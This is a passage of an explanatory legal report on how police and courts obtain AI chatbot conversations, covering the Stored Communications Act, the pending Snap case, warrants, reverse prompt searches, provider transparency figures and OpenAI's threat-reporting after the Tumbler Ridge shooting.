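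Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the ruling upset a decades-old understanding of the Act. Snap and Meta similarly argued to the California Supreme Court that every court to decide the question had found that the Act blocks both civil and criminal subpoenas for covered communications (MLex, *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act*, 2025).

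Defence lawyers have a fairness argument that the companies find harder to answer. Prosecutors can get a warrant for a dead man's messages, but a defendant cannot. NACDL's *Snap v. Pina* (2025), a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and several public defenders, argues that the Act does not give providers an unqualified evidentiary privilege. That argument does not depend on how companies use messages, so a court could let defendants have evidence without removing everyone else's protection.

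The California Supreme Court (2026) is considering whether the Act bars a social media company from answering a criminal defendant's subpoena, and whether Pina had shown good cause for his. At the Lectern's *Based on an issue not raised by the parties* (2018) describes an earlier decision on the first question, in which the court let defendants subpoena posts that users had made public but treated restricted messages differently. In 2020 the court raised the business-model theory in another case but did not decide it.

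The California Supreme Court agreed to hear *Snap* on 18 September 2024, and the parties had finished their briefs by 24 January 2025, according to the law firm GMSR's case page, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The case was still pending on 31 July 2026. It was not on the court's calendar for 3 November (*Supreme Court Oral Argument*, 2026), and no decision had been found by early December. Meanwhile, lawyers can cite the Court of Appeal's opinion for its persuasive value, but it binds no other court. The Supreme Court could avoid the larger question by finding that Pina lacked good cause.

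### What the ruling would mean for companies that train on chats

Most large chatbot companies train on consumers' chats unless the user opts out. If the business-purpose reading prevails, those chats could lose the Act's protection, and section 2702 would no longer stop a provider from handing them over voluntarily. EFF gives this as a main reason for asking the court to reverse. The Fourth Amendment might still require a warrant when police compel disclosure, but it would not stop a company from volunteering the chats or a private litigant from subpoenaing them.

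People outside the United States have more to lose, because foreigners abroad generally cannot claim Fourth Amendment protection. Yamada's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications* describes a brief opposing the ruling on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation and groups in countries including Pakistan and India.

The ruling would also give the training setting a legal importance it lacks today. Opting out of training would help a user argue that the company holds the chat only to provide the service. Business customers would be in a better position because OpenAI does not train on their chats by default. The Act might therefore protect a chat typed into an employer-paid ChatGPT account but not the same chat typed into a personal account.

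Providers can reply that training is not a separate service because it improves the processing the customer asked for. This is plausible for training but much less so for advertising. They can also cite *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), in which a federal court in New York found that YouTube's right to look for and delete infringing private videos was part of its storage service and did not remove the videos from the Act's protection. By the same reasoning, a company that scans chats for threats would keep its status as a remote computing service, but *Viacom* does not settle what happens when the company uses the chats to build its next product.

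A California state court's decision on a federal statute would not bind federal judges or other states, but it would still matter a good deal because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California and must answer subpoenas there.

### What happens when someone breaks the Act

The Wiretap Act, which governs live interception, has an exclusionary remedy, as McCutcheon points out, but the Stored Communications Act does not. It provides for lawsuits instead. A person harmed by a knowing or intentional violation can sue the provider or others responsible and recover at least $1,000. Suing the federal government is harder, since the violation must be wilful, but the minimum award is $10,000. A provider that relied in good faith on a warrant, court order or grand jury subpoena has a complete defence. These remedies are of little use to people who never learn about the disclosure,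 or to a defendant who mainly wants to keep a chat away from the jury.

### California's stronger law

Some states set stricter rules than federal law. The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), which took effect in 2016, has no 180-day rule. State and local investigators generally need a warrant to get electronic communication information from a company for a criminal case, including much of what federal law treats as non-content, such as IP addresses and the times of messages. They can still get basic subscriber details, such as the customer's name, with less than a warrant.

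CalECPA also suits chatbots better than the federal Act does. Its definition of an electronic communication service includes one that stores information about electronic communications, so the distinction between carrying messages and processing data matters less. Investigators must normally notify the target when they carry out the warrant, although a judge can delay the notice. A defendant can ask the court to suppress evidence obtained in violation of CalECPA, a remedy federal law does not provide when officers violate the federal Act.

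If state police in Sacramento wanted the roofer's IP log, they would need a warrant, while a federal agent in the same city could get the login addresses with a subpoena. CalECPA does not bind federal agents or the police of other states, even when they serve demands on a company in San Francisco. Campus police at a public university must follow it. ACLU of Northern California's *This Ruling Protects Your Privacy on Social Media* describes how police at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tried to make Instagram hand over detailed records about two activist accounts, and how a court limited the demand under federal and state law.

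CalECPA would not make up for the lost protection if *Snap* stands, as ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued in its brief. The statute limits what government agencies may demand, but it lets companies volunteer information unless another law forbids it, and at present that law is mainly section 2702. An agency that receives volunteered information must usually destroy it within 90 days unless it gets consent or a court order, but officers would already have read the chats.

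Other states have passed narrower laws. In 2013, Texas began requiring a warrant for stored email of any age, and in 2019 Utah required one for data that people send to a remote computing service. The Utah law would probably cover a chatbot's records if the state's courts accept that a chatbot is such a service.

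## How investigators obtain a named user's chats

When police already have a suspect, they usually ask the provider to preserve the suspect's account, use a subpoena to confirm whose it is, and then apply to a judge for a warrant for the chats. The provider checks the warrant and sends a file, which officers search in their own offices. Investigators can also avoid the provider by searching the suspect's phone.

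### Preserving the account

An agency that is still gathering evidence for a warrant often starts with a preservation request, which can pause deletion for up to 180 days. The request doesn't cover chats the user types after it arrives, so an agency that wants those has to send another.

An officer needs no evidence to send a preservation request, so agencies can have accounts preserved and never seek their contents. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts and two demands for content covering eight accounts. Agencies may have obtained warrants for more of the preserved accounts later, but the gap suggests that they preserve more accounts than they read. OpenAI says only that it "may" tell users about a preservation request, so they may never find out.

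Kerr has argued that copying an account at the government's request is a seizure, which the Fourth Amendment would require officers to justify. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), partly because the user could still get into his accounts. That reasoning is less convincing for deleted chats, because the user wanted them gone and they may still exist only because of the government's request.

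### Confirming whose account it is

Police often know a suspect's email address without knowing whether he has a ChatGPT account. They can find out with a subpoena for the account details.

A mistake at this stage can lead officers to the wrong person's conversations. A family or a café's customers may share one IP address, and a parent may pay for a teenager's subscription. Before applying for a warrant, a careful officer looks for a second link between the suspect and the account, such as a recovery phone number or logins that match the suspect's movements.

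### The warrant application and the Maine case

The officer must then convince a judge that the account probably contains evidence of a crime. Showing that the suspect committed the crime and owns a ChatGPT account is not enough, because most chatbot users don't discuss their crimes with the chatbot.

Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* discusses the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data, which Thomas Brewster of *Forbes* reported in October 2025 after a court in Maine unsealed the records. Homeland Security Investigations was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The link to OpenAI was unusually direct because the administrator had told an undercover agent in online chats how he used ChatGPT, including specific prompts and all or part of the replies.

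The prompts appeared to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. They were useful because they were distinctive enough to point to one account. DHS agents asked OpenAI for that user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data, and the company sent back an Excel spreadsheet. The government has since arrested a suspect in the case, *U.S. v. Hoehner*.

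Pfefferkorn quotes the affidavit's paragraph on the court's authority. It cites section 2703(a) of the Stored Communications Act for stored messages, 2703(b)(1)(A) for content held by a remote computing service and 2703(c)(1)(A) for account records. Under 2703(b)(1)(A), the government can use a warrant to get content without notifying the user. The affidavit also cites section 2711, which lets a court with jurisdiction over the offence issue a warrant to a company in another state, so a judge in Maine could order a company in San Francisco to produce records.

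Pfefferkorn thought this warrant was properly limited because the affidavit tied one particular user to the sites. But the warrant still stretched OpenAI's rule that a request must identify the account, since agents supplied the text and left the company to find the user who had typed it. If OpenAI can find one person this way, it can probably find everyone who typed a given phrase.

Many warrants for online accounts are too broad. Suppose police suspect someone of committing fraud in spring 2026, and the warrant covers "all records" from an account he opened in 2023. The provider would have to hand over three years of chats, including questions about his health, marriage and children. The problem is usually visible in the warrant itself, which may have no start date, list categories that cover everything the company stores, or fail to mention the suspected offence.

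The Eleventh Circuit criticised warrants like this in *United States v. Blake* (2017). The FBI had obtained nearly everything in a suspect's Facebook account, and the court said the warrants should have covered only the period of the suspected conspiracy. It still allowed the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrants in good faith. The ruling gives officers a reason to include date limits, though omitting them had little consequence in this case.

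Judges sometimes deny the government's applications. In February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota denied an application for information that included the names of all of a journalist's YouTube subscribers, because he found no probable cause. Denials are hard to count because the government applies without the other side present and courts usually keep the papers sealed.

### Orders forbidding notice

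Investigators often ask the judge to forbid the provider from telling the user about the warrant. Section 2705(b) of the Act allows such an order, commonly called a gag order, if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, prompt the suspect to flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or seriously damage the investigation. These reasons are sensible when a suspect could wipe his phone, but weaker once the provider has preserved the account and police have seized the suspect's devices.

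The main danger of secrecy is that the user, who has the most reason to object, doesn't know about the order. The provider can challenge it on the user's behalf, but that can be expensive. In 2023 the special counsel investigating Donald Trump served Twitter with a warrant for Trump's account and an order not to tell him. Twitter missed the warrant's deadline while it contested the secrecy order, and the trial judge fined it $350,000. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the fine.

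OpenAI and Microsoft promise to notify users once a gag order expires. Anthropic promises to notify users unless it believes the law forbids notice or there is an emergency, but its report does not cover notice after a gag order ends. A user may therefore learn about a disclosure months later, from a company email or from the prosecution's evidence.

### What the provider checks

OpenAI accepts government demands only through an online portal. A demand must name the officer responsible, describe the records sought and give a deadline. The company says it provides only the data the legal document specifies, so a badly drafted warrant may produce too little data or too much.

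OpenAI makes the firmest commitment on chat content by requiring a warrant. Anthropic says in its report that it challenges or rejects demands that are too broad or vague, but it mentions a search warrant only as an example of how an agency might seek content. xAI's looser policy does not rule out giving up a user's chats in response to a subpoena, though after *Warshak* a company that did so would be taking a legal risk.

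Anthropic also encourages agencies to ask its customers directly for their data where possible. If a suspect uses Claude at work, police might go to the employer, which has its own reasons to cooperate.

Companies that resist may have to pay the government's legal fees. Vercel, which hosts websites for other businesses, went to court over a federal warrant in Nebraska. In a June 2026 agreement filed by the Justice Department (2026), Vercel acknowledged that it had now complied, and both sides asked the judge to order it to pay the government's litigation fees and costs. A large company can afford that, but few would risk it for every user.

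Transparency reports give a partial view of how often providers hand over data.

| Company and period | Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests answered with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | Content | 146 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | Content | 75 | 84 | 62 (83%) |
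| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 307 | 146 (65%) |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | Content | 2 | 8 | 2 (100%) |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 (35%) |

The account figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI counts only accounts whose data it disclosed. Neither company explains why it sent nothing in the remaining cases. It may have rejected the demand or found no matching account. Microsoft separates these outcomes. Of 27,412 requests about its consumer services, it rejected 21%, found no data for 13%, disclosed only non-content records in 61% and disclosed content in 5%. Those services include email, file storage and Xbox, so the figures are weak evidence about its chatbot.

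Government requests for chats are growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI received 13 content requests and 57 non-content requests in the second half of 2024, and about eleven times as many of each in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025. Its transparency page, updated on 23 July, listed no report newer than the one for the end of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

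In Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), Diggs, a former US attorney in Texas, predicted "a lot more warrants" like the one in Maine. Content requests to OpenAI nearly doubled over the following six months.

### Richard Kim's objection

A user can rarely challenge a warrant before the provider complies with it. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of a start-up called Zero Edge, could because prosecutors had already charged him and he had lawyers. *Tech Company CEO Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the accusation that he took about $4 million of investors' money and spent it on cryptocurrency trades and an online casino.

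On 15 June 2026, Kim's lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to block the government's demand to OpenAI. They argued that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose their work on his defence (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). Lee calls the demand a subpoena, but the judge calls it a warrant in her order. The difference matters because, under OpenAI's policy, a subpoena would not be enough to get the text of Kim's chats.

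Schofield told OpenAI the same day not to respond until she had ruled, and gave the government two days to reply. The pause protected Kim because a later ruling could not fully undo the harm of prosecutors reading a defendant's plans for trial.

She then refused to quash the warrant. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that she did not decide whether the search would collect privileged material, but left Kim free to claim privilege over specific items later. Kim had said that he used AI tools for "case-related research". The dispute over dates matters especially here because chats typed after an indictment are more likely to concern the defence than the alleged crime.

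### Searching the file

A warrant for an online account usually works in two stages. The provider first sends everything in the categories the warrant lists, and officers then search it for evidence of the named offence. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows officers to copy electronic data first and review it later. The government therefore often receives far more than it may use, and how narrowly officers search it depends mostly on their own restraint.

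An officer reading a fraud suspect's chats may find a question about buying drugs. The safest course is to stop and apply for a second warrant, because the first didn't authorise a search for drug offences. If the officer keeps reading, the defence may later find evidence of this in search logs, notes about unrelated subjects or screenshots from outside the permitted dates. When the file may contain messages about legal advice, prosecutors can have a separate "filter team" remove privileged material before the trial team sees the rest.

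The file's format can also mislead. ChatGPT lets users edit an earlier prompt and get a new reply, so a flat spreadsheet may not show clearly which version came last or which replies the user saw. Federal evidence rules let a provider's employee certify in writing that the company's records are genuine instead of testifying. Prosecutors still need other evidence to prove who was typing, especially if several people used the account.

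### Searching the phone instead

Police can avoid most of this process if they have the suspect's phone. Under *Riley*, they ordinarily need a warrant to search it unless the owner consents. In the Missouri windshield-smashing case, police relied on the student's consent, so no judge had to find probable cause before they read his chats. If consent is disputed, the outcome may depend on a signed form or body-camera footage.

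If a suspect refuses to unlock his phone, police may try to make him unlock it with his fingerprint. Federal appeals courts have reached different results on whether this violates the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The Ninth Circuit allowed it in a 2024 case involving a man on parole, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in a 2025 case.

An officer who scrolls through the ChatGPT history on an unlocked phone may also be reading remote records, because the app can load old conversations from OpenAI's servers. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court compared using a phone to reach data stored elsewhere to finding a key in a suspect's pocket and using it to search his house. A careful officer puts the phone in flight mode first, or gets a warrant that expressly covers remote accounts.

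The provider plays no part in a phone search, so its staff have no demand to review and its transparency report doesn't count the search. A chat on a phone can be better evidence for prosecutors than the provider's copy, because the phone helps to show who typed it.

### What prosecutors use chats to prove

In the Maine case, the prompts helped identify an anonymous suspect. In the case against Simon Tuck, agents already knew who he was, so they could ask for his account in the ordinary way, and the prompts were part of the alleged wrongdoing. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes an FBI affidavit accusing Tuck of a long campaign against the husband of a woman he knew, including false reports to the man's employer and threats made in his name. The FBI obtained a warrant for Tuck's conversations with Grok in January 2026 and received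 prompts that had produced about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The affidavit also alleges that Tuck used Grok to write a complaint about the husband.

More often, prosecutors use a chat to show what someone was thinking, which is the most tempting use and the least reliable. The Palisades fire defendant, for example, asked ChatGPT about cigarettes and fault. Someone who had just dropped a cigarette might ask that in panic, someone who had started a fire on purpose might ask the same question to set up an innocent explanation, and someone else might be curious. A jury can't tell which is true from the wording alone, so the question's value as evidence depends on when he typed it, what came before it in the conversation, and whether physical evidence points the same way.

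### How many cases there are

The best-known count is still the 12 cases that *The Washington Post* found. In many of them, the chats came from a device that police or an opponent in a civil lawsuit had searched, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. In a handful, the chatbot company had reported the user.

The true number of investigations involving chats is certainly much higher, since OpenAI alone disclosed content 62 times in half a year. Waldvogel and De Vynck point out in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that police and civil litigants don't have to present in court everything they collect, and some of OpenAI's disclosures may have led to no charges.

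Sealing keeps more of these warrants out of public view. The Maine warrant became public only because a court unsealed it and a reporter found it. The warrant for Tuck's prompts was still sealed when Pfefferkorn wrote about it in 2026, and the public learned of it from an affidavit that mentioned it. A defendant may also plead guilty before anyone reads his chats aloud in court.

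## Warrants that search all users for a prompt

An ordinary warrant for chat logs orders the provider to hand over a suspect's conversations, while a reverse search orders it to find the users who match something police know about the crime. Police have mostly used reverse searches in the form of geofence warrants, which identify people whose phones were near a crime scene, and keyword warrants, which identify people who typed a name or address into a search engine. With chat logs, police would ask the provider which users had typed a certain phrase, or just a certain type of question.

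Pfefferkorn calls a warrant to search all users for a prompt a "reverse prompt warrant". The only publicly known example is the Maine warrant. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes it as the first known federal warrant to make OpenAI search by prompt for an unknown user. It was about as narrow as such a warrant can be, because agents wanted a single account.

No warrant seeking every AI chat user who typed a given phrase has become public. That is weak evidence that none exists, because courts often seal these warrants and OpenAI's transparency figures do not count them separately. In March 2026, legal scholars told the Supreme Court that reverse searches of chats were only a matter of time, "if they have not happened already" (*Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, 2026).

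### How a search by prompt would work

Suppose a business receives an extortion letter that reads as if a chatbot wrote it. Police could send the text to each provider and ask which account received it as a reply. Few people would have received the same long passage, so the search would probably return one account or none.

Suppose a warehouse burns down, and police have only a theory that the arsonist asked a chatbot how to do it. A search for one exact sentence would probably miss him, because people word the same question in many ways. Police might instead ask the provider to identify everyone in the county who asked that month, in any wording, how to set fire to a building. To answer, the provider would need software that reads and classifies every stored chat. It may have done some of this already, since providers run classifiers on chats to find breaches of their rules and keep the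 scores.

The law professors warn that such a search would also return chats that came from fantasy, role play or curiosity. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one user in a million asked a given question in a particular week, a worldwide search would return about 800 people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the crime. Limiting the search to one county would help only if the provider's location data were good enough and the arsonist lived nearby.

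### What happened with geofence warrants

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, and it received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to figures the Supreme Court cited in *Chatrie*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that by 2021 they made up over a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Geofence warrants gave police an easy way to get leads in cases that had none, and a search by prompt would appeal to them for the same reason.

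As demand grew, Google worked out a three-stage procedure with law enforcement. In *Chatrie*, Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then the wider movements of nine of them, and finally the names of three. Two of the three apparently had nothing to do with the robbery, according to Lawfare.

Police first asked for additional data and account information for all 19 users. They shortened the list only because Google insisted. The warrant said that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list", but it neither required them to succeed nor explained how they should choose.

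Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought at least the last two stages were unconstitutional because officers could get more sensitive data, and then names, without showing a judge probable cause to think each new batch would contain evidence.

Her objection would apply more strongly to chat logs. The second stage of a geofence search adds another hour of someone's movements, whereas the obvious way to tell a novelist from an arsonist in a prompt case is to read the rest of the conversation, and perhaps the rest of the account.

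Police could meet her objection by returning to the judge before each stage. In one geofence case, a Minnesota detective got another warrant before asking Google for names. Microsoft (2026), in a brief supporting neither side in *Chatrie*, asked the Court to require a new warrant for every new search. That requirement would not satisfy anyone who thinks the opening search of the whole database is itself unlawful.

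The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether all three stages were valid. The Congressional Research Service still described the question as undecided in mid-September 2026, and no ruling had surfaced by early December. The Eleventh Circuit and Texas's highest criminal court will face the same question, because on 30 June the justices also vacated their geofence decisions and told them to reconsider, as Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026) reports. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it is not yet known whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all.

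### *Smith* and *Seymour*

Two appellate courts disagree on whether a reverse warrant can be specific enough. The Fifth Circuit ruled on a geofence warrant in *United States v. Smith* (2024), and Colorado's Supreme Court ruled on a keyword warrant in *People v. Seymour*.

| | *Smith* (2024) | *Seymour* (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What police wanted from Google | Phones near the robbery of a postal worker during one hour | Anyone who had searched for a house over 15 days before a fatal arson there |
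| Was it a search? | Yes, under the Fourth Amendment | Yes, under Colorado's constitution |
| Was the warrant particular enough? | No, it was a general warrant | Yes |
| Did the court allow the evidence? | Yes, because officers acted in good faith | Yes, because officers acted in good faith |

The judges in *Smith* focused on the breadth of Google's search. To find the few phones near the robbery, Google had to look through all 592 million accounts with Location History switched on, and police did not know whom they were looking for. The government argued that it had asked only for information about one place and time. The judges accepted that the results might be narrow but thought the search itself was broad, and compared it with the exploratory rummaging the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent.

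In *Seymour*, the defendant similarly argued that the place police had searched was Google's entire database. The Colorado court thought the size of the database mattered less than the filter. Police had asked for searches of nine variations of one street address over a short period, and Google found five IP addresses. The majority held that the filter greatly reduced the intrusion and made the warrant specific enough. It did not decide whether police also needed probable cause for each person who had searched for the address, but assumed the warrant was defective on that point and let the evidence in anyway. In dissent, Justice Monica Márquez warned that keyword warrants give police unprecedented access to people's "digitized thoughts".

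*Seymour* is closer to the facts of a prompt search, because it concerned words that people had typed. But its reasoning supports only a narrow demand, such as one for a street address, where an employee can check whether a query contains an exact string. If the warrant asks for "questions about arson", someone at the company has to decide whether a chat about a house fire in a novel counts. The warrant then leaves the scope of the search to be set by the company's staff or its classifier.

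Defendants have gained little from this so far. Criminal Legal News cites one exception, *People v. Dawes* (2022), in which a San Francisco trial court excluded geofence evidence under both the Fourth Amendment and CalECPA.

### Whether scanning every account searches every user

In response to *Smith*, the government says that only the results of the search matter. In *Chatrie*, it defended all three stages by arguing that police sought specific information from Google's database and had probable cause to think Google had information that would help solve the robbery. On this view, someone whose account did not match has lost nothing, because no human saw the data.

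There is good support for allowing warrants that make a provider search all users' chats for a prompt. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that police may search premises whose owner is not a suspect if they have reason to believe the evidence is there. An ordinary warrant for one account also makes the provider search its records to find the right customer. In *Chatrie*, the majority held that police conducted a search when they obtained the data, but this does not settle whether Google's scan was already a search of everyone else. Justice Gorsuch's property theory could point the other way. If each person's location data is his own property, as Gorsuch thought Chatrie's was, making a company look through all of it resembles a search of everyone's effects.

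How the scan works should matter. Checking accounts for a fixed phrase reveals nothing about those that do not contain it. Software that sorts conversations by subject has to interpret every one and may leave a label on each. That is much closer to reading everyone's chats, even if police receive only a short list.

The people on the list have a stronger complaint than those whose records were merely scanned. Microsoft argues that police need probable cause for each person who fits the warrant's terms. It relies on *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), in which officers with a warrant to search a tavern also searched the customers. The Supreme Court held that being in the tavern did not give police probable cause to search a customer.

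Microsoft's rule would still allow reverse searches, but only where a match is strong evidence. In the Maine case, the prompts and replies were so distinctive that whoever had received them was almost certainly the suspect. In *Kurtz*, the Pennsylvania keyword case, three justices found probable cause. In the warehouse example, 800 people asked the question, so each has a one-in-800 chance of being the arsonist, assuming the arsonist asked it at all. No judge should treat that as probable cause to read a user's conversations.

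To apply this test, a judge needs an estimate of how many people the search will catch. Microsoft points out that companies are well placed to supply one. A company could run the query, tell the judge the number of matches and disclose nothing else until the judge has decided. This procedure would not satisfy the judges in *Smith*, because the company would still have scanned every account.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act allows it

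A provider could also argue that Congress never authorised reverse searches. In *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act*, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm (2026) concludes that, apart from any constitutional problem, the current Act probably does not authorise them.

The wording gives this view some support. Section 2703 lets the government compel records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which seems to assume that the government has a customer in mind. But the text does not require police to know the customer's name, and under federal rules of interpretation a singular word in a statute normally includes the plural. Officers have cited section 2703 in applications for geofence warrants, and some courts have accepted it as authority. The Homeland Security agent in Maine also relied on it.

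Ohm proposes a new section 2703A that would ban reverse searches by default. At first it would allow only geofence warrants, and only in investigations of serious crimes where police could show they needed one. It would also cap the number of people a company could identify. Police could not use a reverse prompt warrant unless Congress added it to the list of permitted warrants. Utah has already restricted keyword warrants by statute.

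If Ohm is right about the current Act, his argument would help providers resist demands more than it would help defendants, because the Act has no exclusionary remedy.

### What providers can do

OpenAI could refuse most reverse prompt warrants under its rule that a request must identify the account. Pfefferkorn observes that a demand for every account that entered a prompt would violate that rule. But OpenAI complied with the Maine warrant, and it has not said what it would do if a prompt matched 50 people.

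Google's experience suggests that objecting works. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court that it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, usually by writing to police to explain the constitutional problem and refuse to comply with the warrant as written. In more than 2,500 of those cases, police never replied. Some may have solved the crime another way, but many apparently did not think the warrant was worth defending. When disputes reached court, judges repeatedly sided with Google. One warrant it defeated would have exposed over a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico, and another covered large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days.

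These objections came only after Google had answered geofence warrants for years. EFF wants chatbot companies to commit now to fighting bulk demands in court, warning users before complying, and publishing how many bulk demands they receive. Those counts would at least show whether reverse prompt warrants exist.

Not holding the data is a surer defence. Google took this approach with Location History, announcing in December 2023 that it would move the data to users' own devices and finishing the move by July 2025.

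Chatbot companies would find this harder to copy. Customers expect to open an old conversation on any device, and most companies want consumer chats for training. The companies also look for abuse across accounts. A company that can detect the same forbidden question from hundreds of accounts would have trouble persuading a judge that it cannot find everyone who typed a particular sentence. It could still limit how far back police can look by deleting chats sooner.

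## Disclosure without a warrant

Chats can also reach the authorities without a judge's approval. The Stored Communications Act allows providers to disclose messages in an emergency or with consent, and another federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material. Employers and schools may also have their own copies.

| Route | Rule | Must the provider disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay (section 2702(b)(8)) | No |
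| Child sexual abuse material | The provider knows of apparent material on its service (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) | Yes |
| Consent | The sender, the recipient or, for a remote computing service, the subscriber agrees (section 2702(b)(3)) | No |
| Employer's or school's account | The organisation discloses the copy it controls, within the limits of employment, education and privacy law | The provider plays no part |

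### Emergencies and mandatory reports

Police can ask for an emergency disclosure, for example to find a missing teenager, but the provider may refuse. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case. A provider can also use the emergency exception to report a threat it discovered itself.

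The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers only communications that relate to the emergency, so a threat in one chat does not justify giving police three years of the user's chats. But before the disclosure, no judge reviews the provider's belief that there is an emergency, and the Act does not require anyone to tell the user afterwards.

Two other exceptions fit violent threats less well. A provider may disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, and it may give police evidence of a crime if it came across that evidence inadvertently. The second exception is hard to apply to a company that scans its users' chats for signs of crime, because the company was looking for the evidence.

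Section 2258A requires a provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), even if no child is in immediate danger. The provider does not have to search for the material. NCMEC forwards the reports to police. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports between January and June 2026, more than 800 for every government demand for content it received.

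### Consent, employers and schools

A user can show police a chat or agree to let the provider release it. On a business account, the employer may be able to agree instead, depending on what kind of service the chatbot is.

The police department of Ontario, California, paid for an officer's pager and asked the wireless company, Arch Wireless, for transcripts of his messages. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that the company had violated the Stored Communications Act by supplying them, because an electronic communication service needs the consent of a sender or recipient to disclose messages. A remote computing service needs only the subscriber's consent. If courts put chatbots in the second category, which fits them better, an employer that pays for the accounts could let OpenAI give police an employee's chats.

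The employer can also hand over whatever its administrators can read. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a company could consent to a search of an employee's office computer, partly because the company monitored its computers and had told employees that it did.

Public employers and public schools are part of the government, so the Fourth Amendment places loose limits on their own searches. In the pager case, the Supreme Court later found the department's review of the messages reasonable because it had a work-related purpose. Under *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), school officials may search a student without a warrant if they have reasonable suspicion. Federal education privacy law normally stops a school from giving a student's records to police without consent, with exceptions for subpoenas and health or safety emergencies.

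### How OpenAI decides to report a user

OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might tell the police. It was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai described in *Futurism* how many people were angry to learn that the company might report them.

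OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a fuller account of the process:

1. Software flags conversations, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matches with known files.
2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
3. In the most serious cases, staff investigate further and rate the risk against "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not published.
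4. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The threshold in OpenAI's 2026 policy is looser than it first appears. The company calls its criteria "flexible" because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. It adopted that wording after a mass shooting in Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over chats about gun violence. Staff debated whether to contact Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). They banned the account but did not report it. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

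On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She was found dead at the school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. After her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account despite its ban.

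Canadian ministers met OpenAI executives on 24 February and came away disappointed. Two days later, O'Leary wrote to them that OpenAI would report the account if the company found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

Writing 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to rethink its threshold before the attack without rechecking the accounts it had already banned. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year to see whether it should be referred to the RCMP.

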